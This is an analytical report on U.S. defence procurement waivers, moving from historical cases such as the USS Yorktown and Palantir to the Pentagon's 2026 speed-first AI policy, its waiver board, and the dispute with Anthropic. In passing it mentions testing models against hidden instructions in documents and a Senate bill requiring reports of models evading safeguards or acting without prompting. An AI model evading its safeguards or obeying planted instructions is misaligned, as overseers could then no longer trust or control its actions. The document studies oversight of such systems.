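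The $1 billion was a forecast, and it is hard to check because the Pentagon seldom bought the same item both ways. There was also reason for caution about whether officials would carry the policy out, since GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994) found that the department had been trying to reduce its reliance on military specifications for more than 20 years with only modest success.

This time officials did carry out Perry's memorandum, sometimes too zealously. Some programme offices treated its preference for commercial standards as a ban on military ones. The Pentagon cancelled many military standards, including its main one for managing reliability. In 2008 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported a sharp rise in systems that failed realistic testing because they broke down too often or were too hard to maintain. It blamed the abandonment of reliability work during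 the reforms, along with cuts to the staff who oversaw testing. The board could not separate the memorandum's effect from that of the other changes, but it identified a cost that the savings forecast had left out.

The Pentagon then reversed part of the policy. In March 2005 it stopped requiring buyers to get a waiver before citing military standards. In 2008 industry published a new reliability standard, written with the Pentagon's help, to replace the cancelled one.

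### USS Yorktown

The Navy extended the preference for commercial products to its ships. In October 1995 its chief ordered a search for ways to spend less on crews, and the cruiser USS Yorktown became the test ship for a project called Smart Ship. The Navy installed networked PCs running Microsoft's Windows NT to monitor the engines, track fires and flooding, and steer. According to Nextgov's *Navy's 'Smart Ship' passes tests* (1997), the equipment cost $8 million, and the ship completed a five-month voyage with 328 people instead of 376. Other counts differ slightly: Rhea's *Smart ship* (1998) reports 41 jobs cut, and the Los Angeles Times' *Fewer Sailors, More Sensors For Navy Ships* reports 52.

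The U.S. Navy's *Smart Ship Impact on LPD 17 Design* (1997) reports a 30 percent fall in weekly workload and a saving of $2.8 million a year. Computers accounted for only part of this. The project removed 36 watch positions, 16 of them through policy changes that required no new software, such as combining two posts at the helm.

The Navy's final assessment, dated 19 September 1997, judged the project a success. Two days later, off the coast of Virginia, a crew member on the Yorktown typed a zero into a database field. A program tried to divide by it, the database overflowed, and the error crashed every console on the ship's network along with the units that controlled the engines. The fleet said the ship had no propulsion for about two hours and 45 minutes.

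The failure became a public dispute the following summer, when GCN's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998) quoted two critics inside the Navy. Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer, blamed Windows NT. Ron Redman, a technical manager in the office responsible for the ship's class, said that NT had caused several shutdowns and that political pressure had forced it on the project. He would have chosen Unix, an older operating system with a better record of running machinery. The magazine also reported DiGiorgio as saying that a tug had towed the ship to port. The fleet denied the towing, and DiGiorgio said in *Letters to the Editor* (DiGiorgio and Ambur, 1998) that he had never made the claim. The editor stood by the story.

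Richard Rushton, the Yorktown's captain at the time, responded in GCN's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* (1998) that the faults were in the programs running on NT, not in NT itself. Microsoft agreed, and the official leading the Navy's inquiry provisionally agreed too. Rushton also disclosed that the ship had lost propulsion to similar errors twice before. He said that because the ship was a test bed, the project had deliberately left out the checks on entered data that a finished system would have. He called this a reasonable risk and pointed out that the Yorktown had emergency power units, which it used to return to port.

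Rushton was probably right about the immediate cause, since a program that divides by an unchecked zero can fail on any operating system. But DiGiorgio's criticism of the design still holds, because every console shared the same bad value, the system had no backup, and the same failure in combat would have put the crew in serious danger. The deliberate omission makes the Yorktown a case of lowered standards as well as bad programming, since the Navy sent a warship to sea with a known weakness and was ready to declare the experiment a success.

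Rhea reported in September 1998 that, despite the failure, the Navy was going ahead with similar equipment for the Yorktown's 26 sister ships under a $138 million contract with Litton. Walsh's *Navy postmortem tries to pinpoint what went wrong with the 'Smart Ship'* reports that the first installation took 70 weeks instead of the planned nine. It may have cost Litton more than $30 million. Around 2001 the two sides cut the contract short after a few ships. Navy engineers reduced the number of powerful workstations in the design and kept the ships' old copper data cable instead of installing a new fibre-optic network. The Navy also dropped a similar plan for its destroyers and went back to its older, stricter process, in which engineers change control systems step by step. It returned to that process mainly because the commercial approach had proved expensive to fit into existing ships.

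### Urgent purchasing in wartime

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, a commander who lacked a piece of equipment could send headquarters an urgent request for it. If headquarters agreed, it bought whatever was available without first completing the usual requirements process and testing. This waived procedure more than any particular standard.

The largest purchase of this kind was the MRAP, a heavily armoured truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects blasts from below. Marines in Iraq asked for 1,169 of them in February 2005, but mass buying began only in 2007, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. The Pentagon ordered existing designs from several makers and tested the vehicles while factories were already producing them. It eventually bought more than 27,000 for over $40 billion. The early models were too heavy for many Afghan roads,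 so in 2009 the Pentagon ordered a lighter version.

Gates credited the vehicles with saving many lives. Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan, economists who compared units' casualties before and after the vehicles arrived, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2012 that they had saved few more lives than much cheaper armoured Humvees. They could dispute his claim because the military had kept detailed records. The *FY2012 Annual Report* of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, still covered both versions of the vehicle five years after mass buying began. Other urgent purchases left less evidence. DOT&E must report to Congress when a major system goes into use before realistic testing is complete. In fiscal 2012, it produced two such reports, compared with 14 on systems about to enter full production. It seldom reviewed smaller purchases.

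### Palantir and the Army's approved system

The Army's approved intelligence system was the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), which defence contractors built to its requirements. The Army wanted it to combine information from informers, intercepted signals, aerial images and other sources so that analysts could see patterns. By 2012 the Army had spent more than $2.3 billion on it, according to Defense One's *Distributed common ground system comes under fire* (2012). Palantir sold a finished commercial product, Gotham, that did much of the same work, and US special forces in Afghanistan were already using it.

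Palantir's *Complaint* (2016), which opened its lawsuit against the Army, gives the fullest account of what followed. It presents Palantir's side of the case, but it quotes many Army documents. In July 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, the intelligence chief for US forces in Afghanistan, sent an urgent request for better analysis software. An official proposed Palantir as the only product immediately available. The managers of DCGS-A objected and promised a new version of their own system within months. A year later, the Senate Armed Services Committee found that this version lagged considerably behind what the Army had promised.

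In November 2011, roadside bombs in Kandahar killed four soldiers within a few days. The 82nd Airborne Division, which was fighting there, asked for Palantir. Its officers said the software had cut some analysis from days to hours. The Army sent more DCGS-A equipment instead. It approved the request only the following February, after its chief of staff, General Raymond Odierno, intervened. By 2015 the Army had counted 28 requests for Palantir.

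The Army's test command surveyed 100 people who had used Palantir's software, and 96 agreed that it was effective in supporting their mission. The command's report of April 2012 recommended more Palantir servers in Afghanistan. According to the complaint, the command deleted favourable passages after pressure from the Army's intelligence chief, then withdrew the report and told recipients to destroy their copies. The withdrawal was indefensible if it happened as Palantir described, but the survey was weaker evidence than the company implied, because it recorded the opinions of people who already had the software, and at least one surveyor had orders not to compare the software with DCGS-A.

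DCGS-A was thoroughly tested and failed. DOT&E's *DCGS-A* describes a 2011 laboratory trial in which a single secured door separated the top secret part of the system from the rest. Operators managed all the key missions, and DOT&E judged the system mature enough to produce. When a brigade used it in the field in mid-2012, barbed wire and guarded entrances separated the two parts. Most of the data was only secret, but the software that combined it ran on the top secret side, so analysts had to keep crossing the barrier. Reboots and failures interrupted them every eight hours on average. DOT&E found the system not effective, not suitable and not able to survive a cyberattack.

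The Army then removed the top secret part and fixed the most serious security faults. The testing office agreed that the result was at least as good as what soldiers already had, and the Pentagon approved it for full use, although it did not fully meet two of its key requirements. The Army had therefore relaxed the rules for its own system too. In a 2015 trial of a later version, the test unit found all ten enemy activities that testers had hidden in the data. DOT&E now rated this version effective, though users found it hard to work with and the Army's network still left it open to attack.

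When the Army planned the next generation, it invited companies only to develop new software, in a project worth $206 million (Wilson, 2016, *Palantir Wins Challenge To $206M Army Deal*). Palantir could not offer its existing product, and it argued that this restriction broke a 1994 law requiring agencies to buy commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable". Perry's 1994 memorandum had the same aim but explicitly created no right enforceable in court. GAO rejected Palantir's first protest in May 2016 (*Palantir USG, Inc*, 2016), but the Court of Federal Claims ruled in the company's favour that October.

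The judge's opinion, *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (Horn, 2016), describes studies that the Army itself had commissioned. One suggested building the new system on a commercial platform, and another gave its highest rating to a mix of commercial and government software. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2018), the court reasoned that the Army's market research looked only at development, as if the Army had already made up its mind. An appeals court upheld the order in 2018 (*Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, Justia, 2018).

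The courts ordered the Army only to consider commercial products seriously, not to buy Palantir's software, as Federal News Network pointed out. The Army replaced its plan with a series of smaller purchases. It had soldiers try competing products from Palantir and Raytheon, and chose Palantir's in 2019. Of all these relaxations, this one arguably turned out best, because software that units had requested as a wartime exception later won an open competition.

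### Price, war and accidents

| Case | Who wanted it | Who bore the risk | Whether it expired | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Project managers and suppliers, then Paige | Units using the software, and its maintainers | No, the repeal was permanent | No department-wide data |
| Perry's memorandum | The defense secretary | Units using the equipment | No end date, but partly reversed in 2005 and 2008 | Reliability results, years later |
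| USS Yorktown | Navy leaders | The crew | Yes, in effect, around 2001 | A fleet memo, an inquiry and installation records |
| MRAP | Marines in Iraq, then Gates | The same troops | A limited purchase | Test reports and disputed casualty studies |
| Palantir | Units in Afghanistan | The same units | No, the Army adopted it | User surveys, then a competition |

The first three relaxations were made because of price or a wish for cheaper and newer commercial technology, and the other two because of war. None followed an accident or a peacetime crisis. Even in wartime, exceptions came slowly. The Marines waited more than two years for mass buying of MRAPs to begin, and the 82nd Airborne's request succeeded only after the Army's most senior general took an interest. These five cases are on record largely because people argued about them, so they may overstate how hard it usually was to get a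 waiver.

Expiry dates were rare and could apply to the stricter standard. Perry set a two-year limit on blanket waivers that allowed the use of military specifications, but permission to use commercial standards did not expire. Later Pentagon rules, from 2013, required officials to decide within about a year of an urgently purchased item's arrival whether to drop it, keep it for the current conflict, or make it a regular programme.

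The wartime requests came from people who had used the approved alternative under fire and would be hurt if the equipment failed, so their judgement deserves more weight than a savings forecast from headquarters. But a unit in the field can judge only what it sees. The 82nd Airborne's analysts knew how long it took to trace a bomb-making network, but had no way to know whether either system would withstand a hacker.

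## The Pentagon's decision to put speed first for AI

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made faster AI adoption a Pentagon policy in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, which the Department of War (2026) issued as its AI strategy. The memorandum covers every use of AI in the department, sets no end date, and creates a board that can waive requirements. Earlier relaxations had usually covered one product, one war or one kind of standard.

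### What the memorandum orders

Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to set up arrangements with suppliers so that it can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. He wrote that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old". The order is looser than a deadline because it requires the office only to make deployment within 30 days possible. Buyers must treat the ability to deploy that quickly as a "primary procurement criterion", which puts pressure on suppliers that cannot keep up. Hegseth did not tell officials to abandon security tests still running after 30 days. Google took about eight weeks to deliver Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it already had a service on GenAI.mil.

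Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth says he wants to eliminate blockers to several things, including authorisations to operate (ATOs), "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. Read strictly, this means removing whatever delays a test or an approval. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing and certification are themselves among the policies that get in the way. His instructions fit both readings. He wants more reciprocity, in which one organisation accepts another's ATO instead of repeating the assessment, which saves time without abandoning review. He also told officials to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war".

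Hegseth also wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. On that reading, he was accepting models that sometimes do the wrong thing. In large organisations, the word also means agreement among the offices that have to sign off, which would fit the surrounding paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates. On that reading, he was telling projects to start before everyone agrees. The offices that hold out longest are often responsible for testing and security, so the practical effect may be similar.

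Hegseth's memorandum also requires any office that refuses the AI office's request for data to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering within seven days. The AI office ranks projects by speed and impact, and officials report progress every month. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. The memorandum does not require officials who approve a system too quickly to justify their decision.

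That under secretary, Emil Michael, sets up the monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive "non-statutory requirements" and refer other obstacles upwards. In a speech three days later, Hegseth called it a "barrier removal SWAT team" that could take problems to the deputy secretary, according to Lopez. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's note to contractors, describes a second memorandum, dated the same day as the first, that created a separate action group to clear "bureaucratic blockers". That memorandum also made Michael the department's only chief technology officer. In May, Michael told Congress in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026) that he now oversaw the AI office and the centre that manages the Pentagon's test facilities. The official responsible for how fast the department adopts AI therefore also runs the body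 that decides which checks to waive.

### Which requirements the Board cannot waive

The Board's authority does not cover statutory requirements, which Congress has written into law, because officials can waive those only if the law allows it. Much of the approval procedure is Pentagon policy, but some of it is required by law.

| Requirement | Source | Can the Board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing of a major weapon before full production | Title 10 of the US Code | No |
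| Security protections in proportion to risk, with tests at least once a year | Federal information security law | No |
| Validated encryption for sensitive data outside national security systems | Compulsory federal standards, which agencies have had no power to waive since 2002 | No |
| AI security frameworks and teams to assess models | Defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 | No |
| Testing and verification of AI used in national security | President's memorandum of June 2026 | Not without the President's agreement |
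| The Pentagon's own steps and paperwork for an ATO | Pentagon instructions | Yes |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Yes, by the wording of the January memorandum |

The law on operational testing is the strictest of these, but it covers conventional weapons that troops will use in combat, so it doesn't apply to a chat portal. The information security law does apply to GenAI.mil, although officials largely decide how to protect it. The White House budget office also requires agencies to authorize their ordinary systems, so the Board can shorten the Pentagon's ATO procedure more easily than it can abolish the ATO.

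Congress added requirements for AI in the fiscal 2026 act, which became law three weeks before Hegseth signed his memorandum. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions. Many are meant to speed adoption, while others order the Pentagon to write standards and set up a steering committee of senior officials on future AI. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for Pentagon programme managers, lists binding requirements for cybersecurity frameworks, cross-office assessment teams, and "sandbox" environments for testing AI safely. The act also required a review of how the department secures its AI systems, due to Congress by 31 August 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

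The law protects secrecy better than it protects the quality of a model's answers. The Board cannot approve a service that sends sensitive data over unvalidated encryption, but it could approve one whose summaries nobody has checked, unless the standards that Congress ordered in the 2026 act eventually forbid that.

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 is not a statute, but Pentagon officials have to obey it. It requires agencies to give staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to review their buying procedures within 120 days to close the gap between what their staff and the public can use. To carry out the memorandum's testing requirement, the White House gave the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence the same 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods.

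In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, published in the defence journal *War on the Rocks*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) object that the President named no office responsible for assurance and provided no money for it. They are partly right, since he assigned the writing of the test methods but did not say who must run the tests. They also write that he ordered deployment within a month, but the 30-day figure comes from Hegseth's memorandum, not the President's published text.

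### What the Board has waived

No specific waiver by the Board appears on the public record. Kane and Chaudhry credit the Pentagon with clearing non-statutory barriers to AI that were "long overdue for removal", and they describe the Board as the start of that effort. Their judgement is about the general direction of policy, so it cannot show which tests the Board dropped, for which systems or for how long.

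The results are only indirect evidence. ChatGPT Mil and Grok did not reach GenAI.mil until 31 August, so if the Board waived any of DISA's or the NSA's work on them, the waivers did not save much time. The January memorandum also set a six-month deadline for first demonstrations of seven priority projects, including GenAI.mil, drone swarms and AI agents for planning operations. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' progress.

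Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told the trade publication WashingtonExec (2026) that the memorandum also does not mention compensating controls. These are substitute safeguards that an official requires in return for a waiver. For example, if the Board let a command use a model before anyone had tested it against hidden instructions in documents, compensating controls might limit the model to 200 users, bar it from opening foreign files and log every session. The Board may impose such conditions, but the memorandum does not require it to.

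The January memorandum sets no time limit or reporting rule for the Board's waivers, but the President's June memorandum sets both for its own exceptions. The June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the President's AI policy. An agency head can grant an exception for no more than a year, and must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

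Secrecy about waivers also weakens reciprocity. If the Board waives a test so that an Army command can start using an AI agent, a Navy command may then accept the Army's ATO to save time. The Navy's official needs to know that nobody ran the test. If the approval package records the waiver, the official can add a safeguard or refuse. Otherwise, a risk that one command accepted for an urgent reason spreads to commands that had no such reason.

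### Testing staff, software rules and a new name

In May 2025, eight months before the AI strategy, Hegseth cut DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. He also ended its contractor support. His memorandum cited an internal review that found redundant and non-statutory functions in the office. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office must still do what the law requires, such as reporting on major weapons before full production, but it has fewer people for other work, which includes most work on frontier models. Its earlier field test of DCGS-A had exposed problems that did not show up in the laboratory.

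The replacement for the NIST risk management procedure, announced in September 2025, is a smaller change. It keeps the authorization to operate (ATO), and its live monitoring could in principle allow faster approval with little loss of safety. But this monitoring detects attacks and wrong settings, and would not detect a model that gives commanders bad advice.

In one area the Pentagon has written strict rules for AI. Its instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", in force since 8 September 2026, encourages programmers to use AI but classes the code it writes as "unverified input". Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, describes the main requirements:

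- A human must review and approve AI-generated changes to any function that is critical to security or safety.
- AI-generated code goes through the same reviews and security tests as code that people write.
- Teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used.
- Staff may not put nonpublic code into generative AI services that the department has not approved.
- Developers remain fully accountable for the result.

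The instruction can speed up software writing and still keep the checks because programmers already have tools and habits for checking code, whoever wrote it. An analyst who receives a model's summary of 200 reports has no such tools, so an equally strict rule for summaries would be much harder to write.

The Army is also trying to speed up its reviews. It plans to add frontier models to Project Gatekeeper, its automated security checks for vendors' software, according to Mitchell. If this works, the Army will get the benefit of a review with less delay and need fewer waivers.

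In September 2026 the President ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. No regulation changed with the name. In late November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website listed only its head and his deputy, and that spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven. Hegseth's memorandum had promised "single accountable leaders" for the priority projects. Those leaders may exist, but outsiders can no longer look up who holds the senior posts.

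### When skipping a review pays

Hegseth's claim is easier to test as an inequality. Let v be the value of using a system for a month, and E the number of months that a review would delay it. Let p0 be the chance of a serious failure without the review, p1 the smaller chance with it, and L the loss if the failure happens. Skipping the review pays when

v × E > (p0 − p1) × L.

The left side is what an institution gives up by waiting. The right side is the expected loss that the review prevents.

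The following numbers are invented. Suppose a headquarters wants an AI model to draft routine unclassified letters. The model would save $2 million a month, and a review would take six months, so waiting for the review would forgo $12 million in savings. The chance of a serious failure is 5 percent without the review and 2 percent with it, and a failure would cost $50 million. The review therefore reduces the expected loss by 3 percent of $50 million, or $1.5 million. The headquarters should skip the review unless a failure could cost more than $400 million.

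Now suppose a command wants an AI agent that can reroute ammunition and fuel in wartime. Again with invented numbers, the agent is worth $10 million a month and the review takes six months, so waiting costs $60 million. The chances of failure are the same as before, but a failure that leaves units without fuel in battle would cost $5 billion. The review prevents an expected loss of $150 million, so the command should wait unless the review would take more than 15 months, even though the agent is worth five times as much a month as the letter-writing model.

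A command can also choose a shorter review. If two months of testing cut the agent's chance of failure from 5 to 2.5 percent, the review would cost $20 million and prevent $125 million of expected loss. The net gain would be $105 million, compared with $90 million for the full six months. Testing is worth continuing as long as another month prevents more expected loss than a month of using the agent is worth. Testers usually find the most obvious faults first, so a short review is often better than a long one or none.

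The inequality supports the 30-day target less strongly when staff already have an approved model, because v is then only the extra value of the newer one. If the new model in the letter-writing example saves $200,000 a month more than the old one, waiting six months costs $1.2 million. That is less than the $1.5 million of expected loss that the review prevents, so the headquarters should wait after all. A waiver is easiest to justify when staff have no usable tool, but the 30-day target mostly concerns replacements for tools they already have.

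Waiting months for approval also carries risks, because staff who cannot get an approved tool may put official data into a public one. The newer model may also be more reliable than the one it replaces, so delay would keep staff on the model that fails more often. But one model on GenAI.mil serves a large part of a department of three million people, so a single fault can affect many offices at once. Also, p0 is not fixed, because an enemy who learns that the Pentagon has skipped a test will look for the fault that the test would have found.

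E is the only one of the five quantities with much of a public record, because release and launch dates are public for some products. The Pentagon has not published a value for v. Michael told Congress in May that GenAI.mil had 1.4 million users, who had entered more than 65 million prompts in five months. That is about 46 prompts each, or roughly nine a month, but these figures measure how often people used the portal, not what they gained. In his best example, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers, a job that normally takes a team six to nine months. One exercise cannot show whether such an order is as good as one written the usual way. Staff officers also learn a plan by writing it, and they would lose some of that learning.

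Nobody has measured p0 or p1 for frontier models in military use. That would require failure records for systems that went through a full review and for comparable systems that did not. L depends on the use, and for the most serious uses it includes deaths, which officials are understandably reluctant to put a value on. In the January memorandum, Hegseth ordered the AI office to measure deployment speed, cycle times, usage and effect on missions, all of which bear on the left side of the inequality. The only measure of the models themselves he ordered was a set of benchmarks for "model objectivity". The Pentagon will learn a good deal about the effects of delay and very little about what reviews prevent, so its evidence will tend to support Hegseth's claim even if it is false.

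### The case for speed

The argument for speed is that delay also does harm, which is easy to overlook because it is hard to trace. Investigators can trace an approved system's failure to the person who signed for it, but they have no such signature to follow when a unit suffers because a better tool was still under review. The marines who waited two years for mine-resistant trucks are an unusually visible case. An approval system that punishes bad approvals but not harmful delays will be too slow, and Hegseth's memorandum is partly an attempt to correct this.

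Relying on old tools is riskier in war because the enemy adapts. Hegseth called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future", and the President's June memorandum describes rivals who use AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. People outside the Pentagon also worry about slow buying. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists the "lagging pace" of buying innovative technology among the weaknesses that operations in 2026 exposed.

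The campaign against Iran in early 2026 is the best evidence that AI can make a large difference in war. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude inside Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. If AI made much of that possible, losing it for a month would be a serious setback.

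Kane and Chaudhry give the best reply to this case, though they agree that many of the old barriers deserved to go. They argue that military competition depends on how widely a force builds a technology into its work, not on who fields the newest version first. Wide use requires trained staff, people who can evaluate models, and operators who know when a model is likely to be wrong. Operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and they stop using it. On this view, a rushed review lowers v as well as raising p0. The Iran campaign partly supports their argument, since Claude had by then been on classified networks for more than a year, which gave staff time to build it into Maven.

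The same campaign raises L. At 1,000 targets a day, an illustrative error rate of 1 percent would produce ten wrong targets on the first day, and staff checking targets at that pace have little time to find them. The argument from rivals is also incomplete, because Hegseth did not estimate how quickly any rival is fielding AI or how much a month's delay would help it. A rival can also gain from American haste if it finds faults that a review would have caught.

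### Khlaaf and Myers West on settled risk thresholds

Under the inequality, every risk can be traded against a benefit. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that some limits should be in place before anyone weighs risks against benefits. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and published their argument before Hegseth's memorandum.

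During an arms race with the Soviet Union, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed some of the first formal methods for judging the risks of a new technology. He proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed the risks people normally accept in daily life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr held that engineers should measure a risk and that society, through its elected representatives and regulators, should decide how much of it to accept. He considered it a sign of an autocratic society when experts also made that decision.

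Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI with nuclear technology, for which the United States kept demanding safety limits during a real arms race. They argue that an arms race therefore does not by itself justify looser limits. Society has not yet settled how much risk from AI it will accept. In the meantime, they argue, AI companies and some AI safety organisations have made their own, looser judgements and defended them by pointing to competition with China. They think the looser limits will also damage national security, because adversaries can exploit weak systems and models that perform badly will lead commanders into mistakes.

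Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard for AI, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. The UK Ministry of Defence allows this comparison when AI replaces a person. That is reasonable for an AI route planner, whose failures resemble a human planner's. But Khlaaf and Myers West have the better argument where an AI system can fail in a way that no competent officer would, because the staff around it will not be watching for such failures.

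Hegseth's sentence about alignment fits their description closely. He declares one set of risks greater than another for every use of AI, from form letters to targeting, without naming a level of risk that would be too high. Their account of who is to blame fits less well, because a cabinet member acting for an elected president lowered the standard, not the AI companies. Anthropic lost its place on the Pentagon's networks after insisting on its own limits. The complaint about democratic accountability still applies to the Board, because neither Congress nor the public can see which requirements it waives.

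The best reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is in Starr's own work. In a 1969 article in *Science*, he estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose an activity than when others impose it on them, and that they accept more risk as the benefit rises. By his method, the threshold for acceptable risk varies with the use, and armed forces have always accepted dangers that a power station's neighbours would not. A soldier who would otherwise drive an unarmoured truck may sensibly accept an armoured one before testing is complete.

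This reply works for risks that fall on the people who benefit. It doesn't justify the risk to a civilian near a target, who gains nothing from faster targeting and had no say in it. The Pentagon would also still need to state a limit in advance. Apollo Research's proposal to set different limits on failure rates for different uses would meet both concerns. The Pentagon could adopt these limits without giving up the 30-day goal for low-risk uses such as drafting letters.

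### Congress and models already in use

Because the Pentagon is deploying models faster, some members of Congress want it to learn more about them after deployment. Vincent (2026) reported on 8 October in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, had proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions.

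The defense secretary would have 180 days to issue reporting rules. Companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to a model's weights, any theft or sabotage, and any occasion when a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. They would report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material. At least every 90 days, they would certify that their information was still accurate.

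Of the bill's two sponsors, Banks talks about spies and insiders at AI companies, while Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The bill would address both concerns, and the reports it requires on evasions and autonomous actions would give the Pentagon its first regular evidence about p0. But the reports would come from the suppliers. A company can see that someone stole its weights, but it may never learn that its model left a fuel shortage out of a summary on a classified network. Congress would also learn nothing about the Board's waivers from the reporting rules.

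The House Armed Services Committee's draft *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* comes closer to filling those gaps. It includes a Pentagon programme to report and track AI incidents, from development through to use. It would also have the AI office write a framework for approving and deploying models rapidly. For AI that influences decisions about force, it would require rules on testing, human involvement and rapid revalidation. Together, these provisions would let the Pentagon keep deploying AI quickly while starting to track failures.

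Gillibrand had introduced a separate military AI bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), on 2 June. It went to the Armed Services Committee and, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk, has no cosponsors. Authorizations under the bill would lapse three years after it became law unless the secretary renewed them and certified compliance. The Board's waivers have no such expiry date.

The October bill is still a proposal. Its best route into law is probably the defence act, which Congress passes every year. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks describes similar reporting rules as part of that act. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment that would have the Pentagon write voluntary guidance for AI contractors on insider threats. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had got only as far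 as the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The full Senate still had to vote, and the two chambers then had to agree on a single text.

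## Trust in the supplier: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 also ordered officials to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic refused to accept the clause without two exceptions. Within two months the Pentagon had begun removing Claude, then the only frontier model on its classified networks. Hegseth had told the company's executives in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but he objected to the terms on which Anthropic supplied it. The Pentagon gave up a model it valued because it did not trust the supplier.

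### From first use to the removal order

The most detailed public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it was the first frontier model on classified government networks, which it reached through Palantir and Amazon's cloud. Anthropic also passed the usual checks on secrecy. The Pentagon gave it a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude was approved for IL4 and IL5 data in June 2025.

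Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were already looser than its commercial ones. They allowed staff to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see what Pentagon staff typed into the model and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged draft wording by email from early December. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk unless it accepted "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also raised the possibility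 of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted.

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote "we are very close here". A day later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its organisations to remove Anthropic's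 products from all systems and networks within 180 days.

### What each side feared

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. In his view, the President and the officials he appoints decide how the armed forces fight, and a company should not be able to rule out a lawful operation. Michael raised a practical concern, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a news site that covers AI disputes, says that media reports in the court record linked the executive's questions to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.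 Anthropic told the Pentagon that it had no objection to the use of Claude in that operation, but Michael still concluded that the company might disable or alter the model while troops were relying on it.

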